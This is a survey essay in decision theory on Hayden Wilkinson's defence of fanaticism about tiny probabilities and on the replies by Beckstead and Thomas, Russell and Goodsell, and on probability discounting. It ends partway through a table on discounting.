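# Replies to Hayden Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism about tiny probabilities

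## What is fanaticism, and what does rejecting it cost?

Fanaticism is the claim that a tiny probability of a large enough good is better than a modest good for certain, no matter how tiny the probability. It belongs to decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain. Many philosophers find it absurd, and some have built theories of rational choice to avoid it. Its few adherents, including Blaise Pascal, mostly accepted it because a popular theory of choice implied it. Hayden Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020, published in *Ethics* in 2022) argues for it directly. He thinks rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it.

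Wilkinson opens with Dyson's Wager, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. You have $2,000 to give to one of two charities. The first would spend it on bednets, which you are certain would prevent one death from malaria. The second does speculative research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be ubiquitous in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, positronium computers could run blissful human minds forever. There is a tiny chance, say 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, that your donation to the second charity would bring about infinitely many blissful lives. Otherwise it would achieve nothing, and someone you could have saved would die of malaria.

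Each donation is a prospect, meaning an option together with its possible outcomes and their probabilities. The standard way to rank prospects is by expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, Petra Kosonen compares a charity that saves one person for certain with a charity that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The expected values are one life and ten lives, so the second charity ranks higher, even though it has a 99% chance of saving nobody. The same reasoning applies however small the probability, as long as enough people could be saved. For example, a probability of 10⁻²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ people is also worth ten lives in expectation.

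The slide needs values that can grow without limit. Wilkinson gets them from totalism, the view that an outcome is better the more total value it contains. On this view, a further blissful life adds as much to a crowded world as to an empty one. Someone who cares about the average value of lives can also face a version of Dyson's Wager, if a single life could be good enough, or long enough, to raise the average past any finite level.

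Wilkinson's exact definition leaves infinity out. Take any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, and compare two prospects:

- **Safe:** value v for certain.
- **Risky:** value V with probability ε, and value 0 otherwise.

Fanaticism is the claim that, whatever ε and v are, some finite V is large enough to make Risky better than Safe. This claim is stronger than it looks, because 0 is only a point on a scale, and the "losing" outcome might contain billions of happy people. Only the relative sizes of the differences in value between the outcomes matter.

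Wilkinson uses a principle called Stochastic Dominance to get from a large finite prize to the infinite one in Dyson's Wager. Under this principle, one prospect is at least as good as another if, for each level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level. It is better if it is also more likely to reach some level. A chance ε of infinitely many blissful lives dominates the same chance of V such lives. So if the finite gamble is better than saving one life, the infinite gamble is too.

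Stochastic Dominance is much weaker than expected value theory. It allows risk aversion, and it does not rank Risky and Safe taken by themselves, since Safe is more likely to reach v and Risky is more likely to reach V. Wilkinson never assumes that we should maximise expected value, so someone who has already rejected that theory, perhaps because it is fanatical, still has to answer him.

The case against fanaticism rests mainly on intuition, which Wilkinson thinks is unreliable here. In the studies he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. Many respondents in another study rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. People who treat a 1% chance as zero will naturally recoil from a gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of paying off. This is a fair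 reason to be cautious about the intuition, but it doesn't refute it, because people who understand the numbers perfectly well, including Wilkinson, still share it.

### The devil's trades

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why the intuition is hard to keep. In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. You accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

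| Swaps made | Years of happy life on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.990 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | just under 1 in 2 |
| 6,905 | 10⁶⁹⁰⁵ | just under 1 in 1,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each swap looks like an excellent deal. Together they turn a certain year of life into almost certain death that night.

There are only three ways to respond. You can accept that the last ticket is better than the first, which is fanaticism, because the devil could have driven the probability as low as he liked (Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness). You can refuse one of the swaps, which is timidity, the view that you may pass up an arbitrarily large potential gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. Or you can say that every ticket is better than the one before and yet the last is not better than the first, which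 means that "better than" is not transitive.

If betterness is transitive, anyone who rejects timidity must accept fanaticism. Suppose timidity is false. Then, by some standard of what counts as a slight decrease, a big enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight decrease in its probability. We can start from a sure payoff and keep making such trades. No threshold above zero can block them, because there are probabilities close to it on both sides, so one slight decrease reaches the threshold and another goes below it. Finitely many trades can therefore reach any probability above zero, and by transitivity the last prospect is better than the sure payoff.

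Beckstead and Thomas present this as a trilemma and do not endorse fanaticism. They call all three options "deeply unpalatable". They are not inclined to reject transitivity, but they think it would be reasonable to respond to the trilemma by becoming more confident in rejecting it. One of their objections to fanaticism is to the step that leads Wilkinson to his verdict in Dyson's Wager. Anyone who takes that step must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any certain finite payoff. They imagine a civilisation that could build a magnificent utopia but instead spends almost everything on looking for an infinite payoff, even though it is nearly sure that none is possible.

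Wilkinson takes the same reasoning, which he credits to Beckstead, and runs it in one direction. His continuum argument begins with one life saved for certain, moves to 10¹⁰ lives with probability 0.999999, and carries on with ever larger payoffs. About 13.8 million steps bring the probability below one in a million. Besides transitivity the argument needs a principle he calls Minimal Trade-Offs: there is some fixed ratio r, less than 1, such that for any prospect of value v with probability p, a prospect with the lower probability r × p is better if its payoff is large enough. (The published statement has the two prospects the wrong way round.)

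Wilkinson does not rely heavily on this argument. He acknowledges that an opponent can say Minimal Trade-Offs fails at some point, perhaps a vague or unknown one, and that this failure is easier to believe than fanaticism.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a case that makes rejecting fanaticism harder to defend. Suppose a raffle ticket has a 0.1 chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 lives. Now change the raffle so that a win usually saves 10,000 lives, but 1% of the time it malfunctions and saves 999. This is surely an improvement. Change it again, so that a win usually saves 100,000 lives and the malfunction saves 998. After 1,000 such changes, the malfunction saves nobody, and a working win, which has probability 0.099, saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people. A timid theory must accept that, in some case like this, the final raffle is no better than the original. It follows that at some step, multiplying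 the main payoff by ten was not an improvement, because one fewer life would be saved in an outcome 99 times less likely. Such caution over a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving one fewer life is harder to justify than caution about risking a large sure good. The argument assumes transitivity, so a critic who has rejected that assumption can ignore it.

### Multiplying everything by the same number

Wilkinson's next argument starts from Scale Independence, the principle that if one prospect is at least as good as another, it remains so when every value in both is multiplied by the same positive number. The values here are moral values, and on totalism the hundredth life saved counts for exactly as much as the first. The principle would be a bad one for amounts of money, since the hundredth dollar does less for you than the first.

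If fanaticism is false, then for some probability, say one in a million, and some sure value, say 1,000 lives, no prize at that probability is better than the sure thing. A one-in-a-million chance of 10 billion lives may still be better than one life for certain. If it is, multiplying both values by 1,000 changes the ranking, because by hypothesis a one-in-a-million chance of 10 trillion lives is not better than 1,000 lives for certain. The two choices differ only in scale, so Scale Independence is false.

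To keep Scale Independence, the anti-fanatic has to hold that a one-in-a-million chance of any prize, however large, is no better than any positive sure value, however small. This has a worse consequence. If we divide the range between one in a million and certainty into fine steps, there must be two neighbouring probabilities such that no payoff at the lower one, however large, is better than any positive payoff at the higher one, however small. Otherwise, a chain of trades like the devil's would lead from the sure thing to the long shot. If the break falls between 0.1 and 0.1000001, for example, then a 0.1 chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰ people is no better than a 0.1000001 chance of sparing one person a headache. The steps can be as fine as we like, so the difference between the two probabilities can be as small as we like.

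Theories with bounded utility, which put a ceiling on how much any outcome can count, give up Scale Independence. Theories that ignore very small probabilities can keep it but must accept the jump. Wilkinson adds that the jump is a practical problem, because nobody knows probabilities precisely enough to tell which side of it a real choice falls on. To the objection that fanaticism has its own jump, between probability zero and probability almost zero, he replies that the impossible and the barely possible differ in kind, whereas probabilities of 0.1 and 0.1000001 differ only in degree.

 

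Giving up Scale Independence looks like the better of the two ways out. Wilkinson's main further argument for the principle is that totalism has no natural unit of value, so outcomes worth 1 and 2 on one scale are worth 1,000 and 2,000 on another. A ranking that changes when all the values are scaled up must then depend on facts about the outcomes that are not part of the theory of value. He calls this "double-dipping". An opponent can reply that 1,000 lives and one life are different outcomes whatever the unit, and that a theory of risk may take the difference into account. Wilkinson allows for a version of totalism with a richer scale, but finds it less parsimonious and sees no independent reason to adopt it.

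### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

The arguments Wilkinson trusts most concern things that nobody can now affect. They adapt an old objection to averageism, the view that we should aim for high average wellbeing. On that view, whether it is good to have a child today depends on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, so a conscientious person would have to study Egyptology before deciding whether to have one.

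Totalism avoids this when outcomes are certain. To avoid it under risk as well, a ranking of prospects must satisfy Background Independence, which says that adding the same known background to two prospects never changes which is better. If the principle fails, the ranking of some pair of prospects depends on how much value ancient Egypt contained, even though neither prospect affects that value. Wilkinson thinks this is reason enough to accept the principle.

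But the anti-fanatic who accepts it still faces a problem, because the background may be uncertain. In an example adapted from Kosonen, Safe creates one happy life for certain, while Risky creates four with probability 0.4 and otherwise none. A distant planet, which you cannot influence, has no happy lives with probability 0.4, and one, two or three with probability 0.2 each. Risky creates its four lives exactly when the planet has none. We can now count the total number of happy lives under each option.

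| Total happy lives | Chance with Safe | Chance with Risky |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At least 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| At least 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| At least 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Neither prospect dominates the other without the planet, but Risky dominates Safe when the planet is included. The same construction works for a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,001 lives, if the planet's possible populations range up to a million.

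Wilkinson's own version does not link the gamble to the background. Suppose B is your uncertainty about the value of events in ancient Egypt, which is independent of your choice. For any total value u, Safe raises the total to u or more only when B falls short by v or less. If V is huge, Risky can make up almost any shortfall, but only with probability ε. Risky is therefore more likely to reach u if the chance of a near miss is small enough compared with the chance of missing by more. Stochastic Dominance requires this for every u, however low. A bell curve fails this requirement because, when u is low enough, most of the probability below u lies close to it. The distribution needs a heavy tail, one that thins out slowly.

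A Cauchy distribution has such tails. It resembles a bell curve in the middle, and half its probability lies within a distance called its scale from the centre. A scale of at least v/ε suffices, Wilkinson reports, so 1,000,000 when v is 1 and ε is one in a million. Centre such a distribution on zero and the chance of a total of at least zero is about 0.50000032 with Safe and, for an enormous V, about 0.50000050 with Risky. The margin is minute, but with V large enough it favours Risky at every level. (One sentence in the published paper names the safe prospect as the dominant one, by a slip.)

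The anti-fanatic must therefore say that Risky is no better than Safe if the facts about Egypt are known, but better if they are uncertain in this way. Wilkinson concedes that this is milder than having the ranking depend on the facts themselves, since we may know enough about Egypt to rule out so wide a spread. At a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, the sufficient scale would be 10¹⁰⁰ lives, which no historian would consider plausible. But the background also includes everything else we cannot influence. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) that reasonable uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is enough to produce dominance in many cases with probabilities down to 1 in 10⁹, and probably lower. If so, people who reject fanaticism must still take some gambles that are very unlikely to succeed.

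In the Indology argument, this dependence on uncertainty comes closer to a contradiction. B now stands for your uncertainty about the Indus Valley Civilisation, a Bronze Age society that we know less about than Egypt. We suppose that years of research would settle exactly how much value it contained.

1. Before the research, Risky together with B dominates Safe together with B, so Risky is better.
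2. The research would replace B with some known value b.
3. By Background Independence, adding b to both prospects leaves their ranking as it was, and the anti-fanatic holds that Risky is no better than Safe.
4. This is so whatever b turns out to be.

You must therefore judge Risky better today, knowing that you would withdraw that judgement once you learned the facts, whatever they were. This violates Negative Reflection, the principle that if one prospect would not be better than another whatever the answer to some question, it is not better now. It is hard to see why you should wait for the excavation report before withdrawing the judgement when every possible report would lead you to withdraw it.

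An anti-fanatic does not have to face both objections at full strength. Someone with a bounded utility function can keep Stochastic Dominance and Negative Reflection by rejecting Background Independence, so the Indology argument does not get past its third step. They must then accept the harsher Egyptology objection, that what actually happened in the distant past affects what is better now. Whether this is worth accepting depends partly on whether the fanatic can keep the same principles. Jeffrey Sanford Russell has argued that the fanatic cannot, and Wilkinson (2023), in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, has defended the Egyptology argument against him.

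## Do the premises of the arguments for fanaticism contradict each other?

Russell (2023) argues in *On two arguments for fanaticism* that the principles behind two of the best arguments for fanaticism cannot all be true. One of these arguments is the Indology argument. The other, which Russell draws from Beckstead and Thomas, relies on Separability, the principle that adding the same unaffected background to two prospects never changes which is better, even if the background is uncertain. Background Independence is weaker because it covers only known backgrounds.

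Suppose for now that only the total number of happy lives matters. In the table, X and Y are prospects for our part of the world, and A is what happens in a distant galaxy that we cannot affect. The numbers are illustrative.

| Happy lives | Probability 0.98 | Probability 0.01 | Probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (near) | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Y (near) | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A (distant) | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
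| X and A together | 1,001,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Y and A together | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

X is plainly better than Y, since it offers a much larger good with a much higher probability. Separability then implies that X and A together are better than Y and A together. This means that a 0.98 chance of 1,001,000 lives is better than a 0.99 chance of 1,000. This is a trade like the devil's. The same construction works at other probabilities, so a chain of such trades leads to fanaticism. Anyone who refuses one of them, but agrees that X is better than Y, makes their choice depend on a galaxy that nobody can affect.

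Russell also gives a proof that does not use the chain. It applies Separability to cases like the distant planet described earlier. If Risky is better with the planet included, it is also better without the planet. The argument holds for any probability above zero.

### An extra coin

The St Petersburg game poses a problem for Separability. The game has infinitely many possible prizes, all finite, and the prize doubles each time its probability halves. Let W be such a game, played for happy lives. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If this happens on the first flip, there are 2 happy lives, on the second 4, on the third 8, and so on. Let X and Y be prospects with the same probabilities as W but one life fewer in each outcome, so that each offers a 1/2 chance of 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7, and so on.

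By Stochastic Dominance, W is better than both X and Y. By Separability, having W both here and in a distant galaxy is then better than having X here and W there. By Separability again, having X here and W there is better than having X here and Y there.

But we have not yet specified which outcomes of X occur with which outcomes of Y. Russell does this with a bonus coin. If it lands heads, X yields 1 life, and Y yields one life fewer than twice the outcome of W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap roles.

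| Bonus coin | First heads in the main sequence | W | X | Y | X and Y together | Two copies of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Flip 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heads | Flip 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Heads | Flip 3 | 8 | 1 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Tails | Flip 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Tails | Flip 2 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Tails | Flip 3 | 8 | 15 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

X and Y still have the right probabilities, but together they always produce exactly as many lives as two copies of W. So two copies of W would have to be better than a pair that produces the same number of lives in every possible case, which is impossible.

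This could not happen if W had a finite expected value, because X and Y would then each be worth one life less than W on average. But each possible prize adds one life to the expected value of W (2 × 1/2, then 4 × 1/4, and so on), so the total is infinite, and it stays infinite if we take one life away from every prize.

We could reject Stochastic Dominance instead. It combines the idea that prospects with the same probabilities of the same outcomes are equally good with the idea that a prospect that is sure to turn out better is better. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, who first proved the underlying result in 2009, rejected the first idea. But then it would matter morally which coin flips determine the number of lives, which Russell finds untenable. He is also unwilling to give up the second idea.

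Beckstead and Thomas partly anticipated this, writing that modest violations of Separability might be acceptable and that they objected to the dramatic ones that timidity requires. Russell grants that their particular cases might still succeed, but thinks we should trust our intuitions about them much less. If Separability is false, a choice between W and X can depend on whether there is another St Petersburg game in a distant galaxy.

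*A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation* (Goodsell 2020) uses a related case against the Egyptology objection to averageism. God tosses a coin until it lands tails, then presses a red or a blue button with equal probability. You must set one of the buttons to create people on Jupiter: 2 if there was one toss, 4 if there were two, 8 if there were three, and so on. A representative of Saturn will set the blue button to create the same number of people on Saturn. All these lives would be good.

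If you choose red, one planet gets its people whichever button God presses. If you choose blue, there is a 1/2 chance that both planets get people and a 1/2 chance that neither does. Choosing red gives a 1/2 chance of 2 people, 1/4 of 4, 1/8 of 8, and so on, while choosing blue gives a 1/2 chance of none, 1/4 of 4, 1/8 of 8, and so on. Red dominates blue, even though every possible person has the same chance of existing either way. Red is better only because Saturn's representative chose blue, which you cannot affect. Goodsell adds that Saturn's representative could have been Ramesses II in ancient Egypt.

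The contradiction also assumes that extra lives elsewhere can make up for lost lives here. Russell replaces this assumption with Compensation, the more general principle that a large enough change in one part of the world can make up for any change in value in another. Someone could keep Separability by rejecting Compensation, perhaps because they think there is a limit to how much value a galaxy can hold. But rejecting Compensation does not help the fanatic, because Russell also proves that Stochastic Dominance and Separability, with some modest further assumptions, imply that fanaticism is false.

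### A game better than all its prizes

The Indology argument does not use Separability. Its main premises are Stochastic Dominance, Background Independence and Negative Reflection, which says that one prospect is not better than another if, whatever you learned, you would no longer judge it better. Russell proves in the working-paper version of *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) that Stochastic Dominance and Negative Reflection alone rule out fanaticism.

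If fanaticism is true, we can design a St Petersburg game that is better than any of its own prizes. We choose the prizes in order and make each so large that the small chance of winning it is better than getting the previous prize for certain. Fanaticism guarantees that such a prize always exists. Now consider two such games, decided by separate coins, where the second has slightly better prizes.

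1. The second game dominates the first, so it is better.
2. Suppose you learn the result of the second game but not of the first. You now compare a known, finite prize with a game that is better than any such prize, so the second game is not better.
3. This is so whatever the result was.
4. By Negative Reflection, the second game was not better to begin with, which contradicts step 1.

The premises of the Indology argument are therefore inconsistent. In 2022 Wilkinson called the anti-fanatic's inconsistency "far more absurd than simply accepting Fanaticism", but the fanatic's position has the same kind of inconsistency. The fanatic also cannot dismiss Russell's case for involving infinitely many outcomes, because the heavy-tailed background in the Indology argument involves infinitely many too.

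Russell raises a less serious problem as well. Many people think that some goods are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and yet they are not equally good. His example is a three-day wilderness hike and a moving one-person show. Adding a free sticker to the hike does not make it better than the show. Now consider three prospects that depend on a coin:

| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
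| Plain | Hike | Show |
| Sweetened | Hike and sticker | Show |
| Reversed | Show | Hike |

Sweetened is better than Plain, and Plain is as good as Reversed because the probabilities are the same. So Sweetened is better than Reversed. But it is not better given either heads or tails, so Negative Reflection implies that it is not better overall. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) side with Stochastic Dominance in such cases. If they are right, anyone who believes in incomparable goods should reject Negative Reflection. Russell would rather reject incomparability.

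This does little to help the fanatic, because the sticker case does not undermine Positive Reflection, another principle that conflicts with fanaticism. Positive Reflection is the principle that if one prospect is at least as good as another whatever the answer to some question, it is at least as good before we learn the answer.

Russell supports it with an argument about the value of information. Suppose that taking a gamble is not as good as leaving it when you don't know how many people are in the universe, but would be at least as good if you knew the number, whatever it was. You could find out the number and take the gamble only if taking it is then at least as good as leaving it. You would always take it, so this policy amounts to taking the gamble now, which is not as good as leaving it. It seems absurd that acting on better information could be worse than ignoring it.

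### Weaker principles and four ways out

Both arguments for fanaticism can be rebuilt from weaker principles. For the argument about distant galaxies, Russell considers Simple Separability, which restricts Separability to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. This restriction excludes St Petersburg games, so Simple Separability is consistent with Stochastic Dominance. Together with Compensation, these two principles imply fanaticism. But Russell asks what reason we could have to accept Simple Separability that would not also support Separability in full. If distant events are irrelevant because we cannot affect them, it should not matter how many outcomes they might have.

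Goodsell's work gives a further reason to be wary of finite restrictions. Suppose only Ann and Bob exist. In one prospect, both get the same St Petersburg prize in wellbeing. In another, one of them, chosen at random, gets 2 units and the other gets twice the prize. Ann and Bob each have the same chance of any given level of wellbeing in both prospects, but the second always contains 2 more units in total. So Goodsell's problem can arise with only two people, if there is no limit to how good a life can be.

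Russell replaces Negative Reflection with the Sure Thing Principle. Suppose two prospects are equally good if some event does not happen. Under this principle, one is at least as good as the other overall exactly when it is at least as good if the event does happen. Applying the principle repeatedly covers questions with finitely many answers but not infinitely many, so it does not lead to the contradiction above.

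The premises of the new argument are the Sure Thing Principle, Stochastic Dominance, Background Independence, Compensation for both gains and losses, and Simple Comparability. Simple Comparability is the assumption that a fair coin flip between a good and a bad outcome is good, bad or neutral. Russell derives fanaticism about gains, losses or both from these premises. Fanaticism about losses is the view that, for any finite loss, a tiny probability of some larger finite loss is worse than incurring that loss for certain.

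One of Russell's examples shows why losses matter. Suppose the utility of n happy lives is −1/2ⁿ, so zero lives have utility −1, one life has −1/2 and two lives have −1/4. Utility always stays below 0, so there is no fanaticism about gains. Adding a known background population shrinks all the utilities in the same proportion, so Background Independence holds. But if we extend the formula to outcomes with negative value, the utilities have no lower limit. An outcome of value −10 has utility −1,024, and one of value −20 has utility −1,048,576. A 1 in 1,000 chance of value −20, and otherwise value 0, is therefore worse than value −10 for certain.

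The conclusion is therefore weaker than the one Wilkinson wanted, since someone could accept fanaticism about losses and still prefer Safe to Risky. Russell sees four ways to respond, if we keep Stochastic Dominance and the transitivity of betterness:

1. Accept Positive or Negative Reflection and reject fanaticism. We must then give up either Background Independence or Compensation.
2. Reject both reflection principles but keep the Sure Thing Principle. Russell thinks this looks unprincipled, because the arguments for all three are so similar. We must still accept some form of fanaticism or give up Background Independence or Compensation.
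3. Reject the Sure Thing Principle too, as theories that ignore tiny probabilities do. Fanaticism is then an open question, but having more information can make us worse off even in simple cases.
4. Give up Simple Comparability. On Tarsney's austere theory, taking a fanatical gamble is neither better nor worse than refusing it.

Russell does not choose between them. He says that part of fanaticism's appeal came from its place in an elegant theory on which we should maximise expected total value. Once infinitely many outcomes are possible, that theory loses Separability and the reflection principles, while some anti-fanatical theories can keep them. But keeping them means giving up something else, and he thinks all the consistent views are "very strange".

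### Wilkinson's reply

Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024) concedes that the argument from unrestricted Separability "does indeed fail". In 2022 Wilkinson ranked the Indology argument as his most compelling, but he now leads with the Egyptology argument, in a version that does not use Negative Reflection.

He rejects Simple Separability as a replacement, partly for Russell's reason and partly because it would allow present choices to depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played a St Petersburg game. It also might rarely apply in practice, because even if we were certain that the value of events in ancient Egypt lay between 0 and 1,000, it could take infinitely many values in that range.

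His own replacement is Separability for Independent Options ("option" is his word for a prospect). It applies only when the background is probabilistically independent of both prospects, so learning how either prospect turned out would not change the probabilities for the background. This blocks Russell's counterexample, because two copies of W that always match are not independent, and the bonus coin makes X and Y dependent. It also blocks the argument from the distant galaxy, where A produces lives exactly when X does.

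But the heavy-tailed uncertainty about Egypt from Wilkinson's earlier paper is independent of your choice. If it is wide enough, Risky dominates Safe when we include it. The new principle then implies that Risky is also better than Safe when we leave that uncertainty out, and fanaticism follows.

This version avoids one weakness of the original. Tarsney found that background uncertainty does not make a gamble dominant if its chance of success is small enough. Wilkinson no longer needs anyone to be so uncertain about Egypt. He can use an imaginary background, because the new principle implies that the ranking with that background also holds without it.

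The new principle also has consequences for prospects that don't involve tiny probabilities. Whenever one prospect has a higher expected value than another, some independent background makes it dominant. So a 0.51 chance of saving two lives must be better than saving one life for certain. Someone who thinks it reasonable to save the one life therefore has grounds unrelated to fanaticism for rejecting the principle. Wilkinson accepts that his premises imply almost all the verdicts of expected value theory.

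Wilkinson's simplest argument for limiting Separability to independent backgrounds is that Stochastic Dominance and transitivity are more compelling than Separability, so we should keep only as much of Separability as they allow. This explains why we need a restriction, but not why it should be this one, since Simple Separability is also consistent with Stochastic Dominance.

Wilkinson also considers an answer based on risk. Suppose you hold a ticket that saves a life if a coin lands heads. Adding another ticket on heads would save a second life if the coin lands heads, while adding a ticket on tails would guarantee that you save exactly one life. The two extra tickets are equally good by themselves, but it seems reasonable to care which one you add. He rejects this answer because his own premises rule out almost all such concern for risk.

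A version of the Sure Thing Principle that covers infinitely many answers would justify the restriction, but the fanatic cannot accept that version. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) shows that the preferences behind the St Petersburg paradox violate such a principle. Whatever prize one St Petersburg game yields, a second, independent game is better than that prize. The principle would therefore rank the second game above the first, even though the two games are equally good.

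Wilkinson therefore proposes the weaker Sure, Same-But-Shifted Thing Principle. It applies when the answer to some question would change your comparison of two prospects only by adding the same value to both. If one prospect would be better whatever the answer, it is better overall. The principle applies to the Egypt case, because learning Egypt's value b leaves you comparing Safe plus b with Risky plus b. It does not apply to the two St Petersburg games, because learning the result of one leaves you comparing a fixed prize with an unplayed game, and the prize varies with the result. Wilkinson argues that betterness depends on differences in value, not absolute levels, so adding the same value to every outcome makes no relevant difference.

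This partly answers Russell's complaint, because it gives a reason to accept the restricted principle without also supporting full Separability. But the argument still depends on Background Independence. Someone with bounded utility can reject Background Independence and still accept the shifted principle, since their theory satisfies even the infinite version of the Sure Thing Principle. Wilkinson assumes Background Independence in his rationale, and he allows that a reader may disagree.

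The restriction also gives up part of the original intuition, which was that events we cannot affect are irrelevant whether or not they are correlated with our prospects. Wilkinson objects that Simple Separability would let Nefertiti's game matter, but his own principle lets it matter if the same coin decides her game and yours. Such correlations should be rare, so this is a less serious problem than having ordinary choices depend on what happened in Egypt. But the fanatic can no longer appeal to a general rule that events we cannot affect are irrelevant.

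Wilkinson believes, but does not prove, that his principle is compatible with Stochastic Dominance and fanaticism. Neither Russell nor Goodsell appears to have published a direct answer. In *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, Russell revises the usual statement of Stochastic Dominance for incommensurable and infinite values, but defends the idea behind it.

Goodsell's later work is more favourable to the fanatic. *Decision theory unbound* (2024) argues that an attractive decision theory can allow unlimited value. In *Symmetries of Value* (2025), Goodsell proves that such a theory can consistently include Stochastic Dominance and the principle that adding the same constant to every outcome of two prospects never changes which is better. The theory is fanatical because it ranks finite gambles by expected utility and sets no upper limit on utility. A fanatic can therefore consistently accept a principle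 very close to Wilkinson's Background Independence. The proof does not show that Background Independence itself can be consistently accepted, because Goodsell's axiom for mixing prospects combines only two at a time, while Wilkinson's background has infinitely many possible values.

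## Can tiny probabilities simply be ignored?

The most direct way to avoid fanaticism is probability discounting, which treats small enough probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it in the eighteenth century as a solution to the St Petersburg game. With a threshold of one in a million, only the first 19 prizes count, so the game is worth about 19 lives instead of infinitely many.

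Kosonen's Oxford thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), examines in detail the idea of ignoring tiny probabilities. One attraction is that the idea handles Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in return for a little money. We can't simply say that the stranger's story has probability zero. If he took us to the Seventh Dimension, where he claims to come from, we ought to become more confident in his story, and on the standard theory no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Someone who ignores tiny probabilities can accept that the stranger might be telling the truth and still refuse to pay.

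The threshold is hard to choose. The Comte de Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, which he took to be a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, a risk that reasonable people ignore. The Marquis de Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Bradley Monton, in *How to avoid maximizing expected utility* (2019), sets his at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he assumes that a coin will not land tails fifty times in a row. He thinks the choice is subjective within reason. Kosonen finds this plausible for personal preferences but less so in ethics, where the question is which prospect is better. Wherever the threshold is, a probability just above it still counts in full, so a large enough prize at that probability outweighs any sure good.

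### Small errors and single lives

Nicholas Smith, in *Is evaluative compositionality a requirement of rationality?* (2014), argues that practical norms must tolerate small errors. A carpenter asked to cut a one-metre shelf has succeeded even if the shelf is very slightly too long. Similarly, Smith argues, no norm of choice can demand infinite precision about probabilities, so we must be allowed to ignore some of the smallest.

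Wilkinson answers that applying this tolerance repeatedly would let you ignore every outcome. Suppose a prospect has a million equally likely outcomes. If you may always leave out one more outcome with a probability of one in a million, you can leave out the first, then the second, and so on until none remain.

Smith could reply that the tolerance applies to the total error, since a carpenter who is allowed to be off by a hair's breadth may not add up a thousand such errors. But a small error in probability can produce a huge error in expected value. Ignoring a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10³⁰ lives lowers the expected value by 10²⁴ lives. Smith's argument therefore works only if we should measure errors by probability alone, which a fanatic will deny.

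Smith's conclusion is also weaker than it looks. He holds that discounting is permissible, not required, and Kosonen points out that he allows the threshold to vary from case to case. If a prospect has only finitely many outcomes, the threshold could be lower than the probability of each one, so that none is discounted. Wilkinson's Risky has two outcomes, so someone could accept Smith's principle and still be a fanatic about Risky.

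Monton argues that we can ignore tiny probabilities because we live only once. One common defence of expected value is that over many gambles, the average result will probably be close to the expected value. But nobody lives long enough to take a quadrillion gambles, so this defence gives no reason to accept a gamble with a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of success.

Wilkinson replies that the moral value of the world depends on the choices of many agents, not just one. This helps with moderately small probabilities, but not with Dyson's Wager. If 10²⁰ people each took an independent gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of success, the chance that any of them would win is still about 1 in 10⁸⁰. The gambles may not be independent either. Kosonen notes that if a vast number of people all paid Pascal's mugger, they would almost certainly all get nothing, because either he has magical powers or he doesn't.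 The same is true of positronium computers, which the structure of the universe either allows or rules out.

### What exactly should we ignore?

The simplest version of the view is naive discounting. You leave out every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, divide the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1, and compare expected values as usual.

Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a raffle ticket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a million lives. Naive discounting values it at 1,000 lives. A better ticket has the same chance of winning, but a win saves between 1,000,001 and 1,010,000 lives, with all 10,000 numbers equally likely. Each number has a probability of 1 in 10 million, so naive discounting ignores them all and values the better ticket at nothing.

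Kosonen considers treating equally good outcomes as the same, but these outcomes all differ in value. Cibinel (2023) starts from a similar difficulty in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*. Some prospects have only improbable outcomes, so discounters need a way to tell which of those outcomes they may ignore.

Lexical discounting uses improbable outcomes to break ties. It therefore ranks the improved ticket above nothing but below saving one life for certain. It can also rank a prospect above an alternative that is never worse and sometimes better. Kosonen's example uses a threshold of 0.03, which is far too high but keeps the numbers readable.

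| Prospect | Chance of $0 | Chance of $10 | Chance of $100 | Value after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
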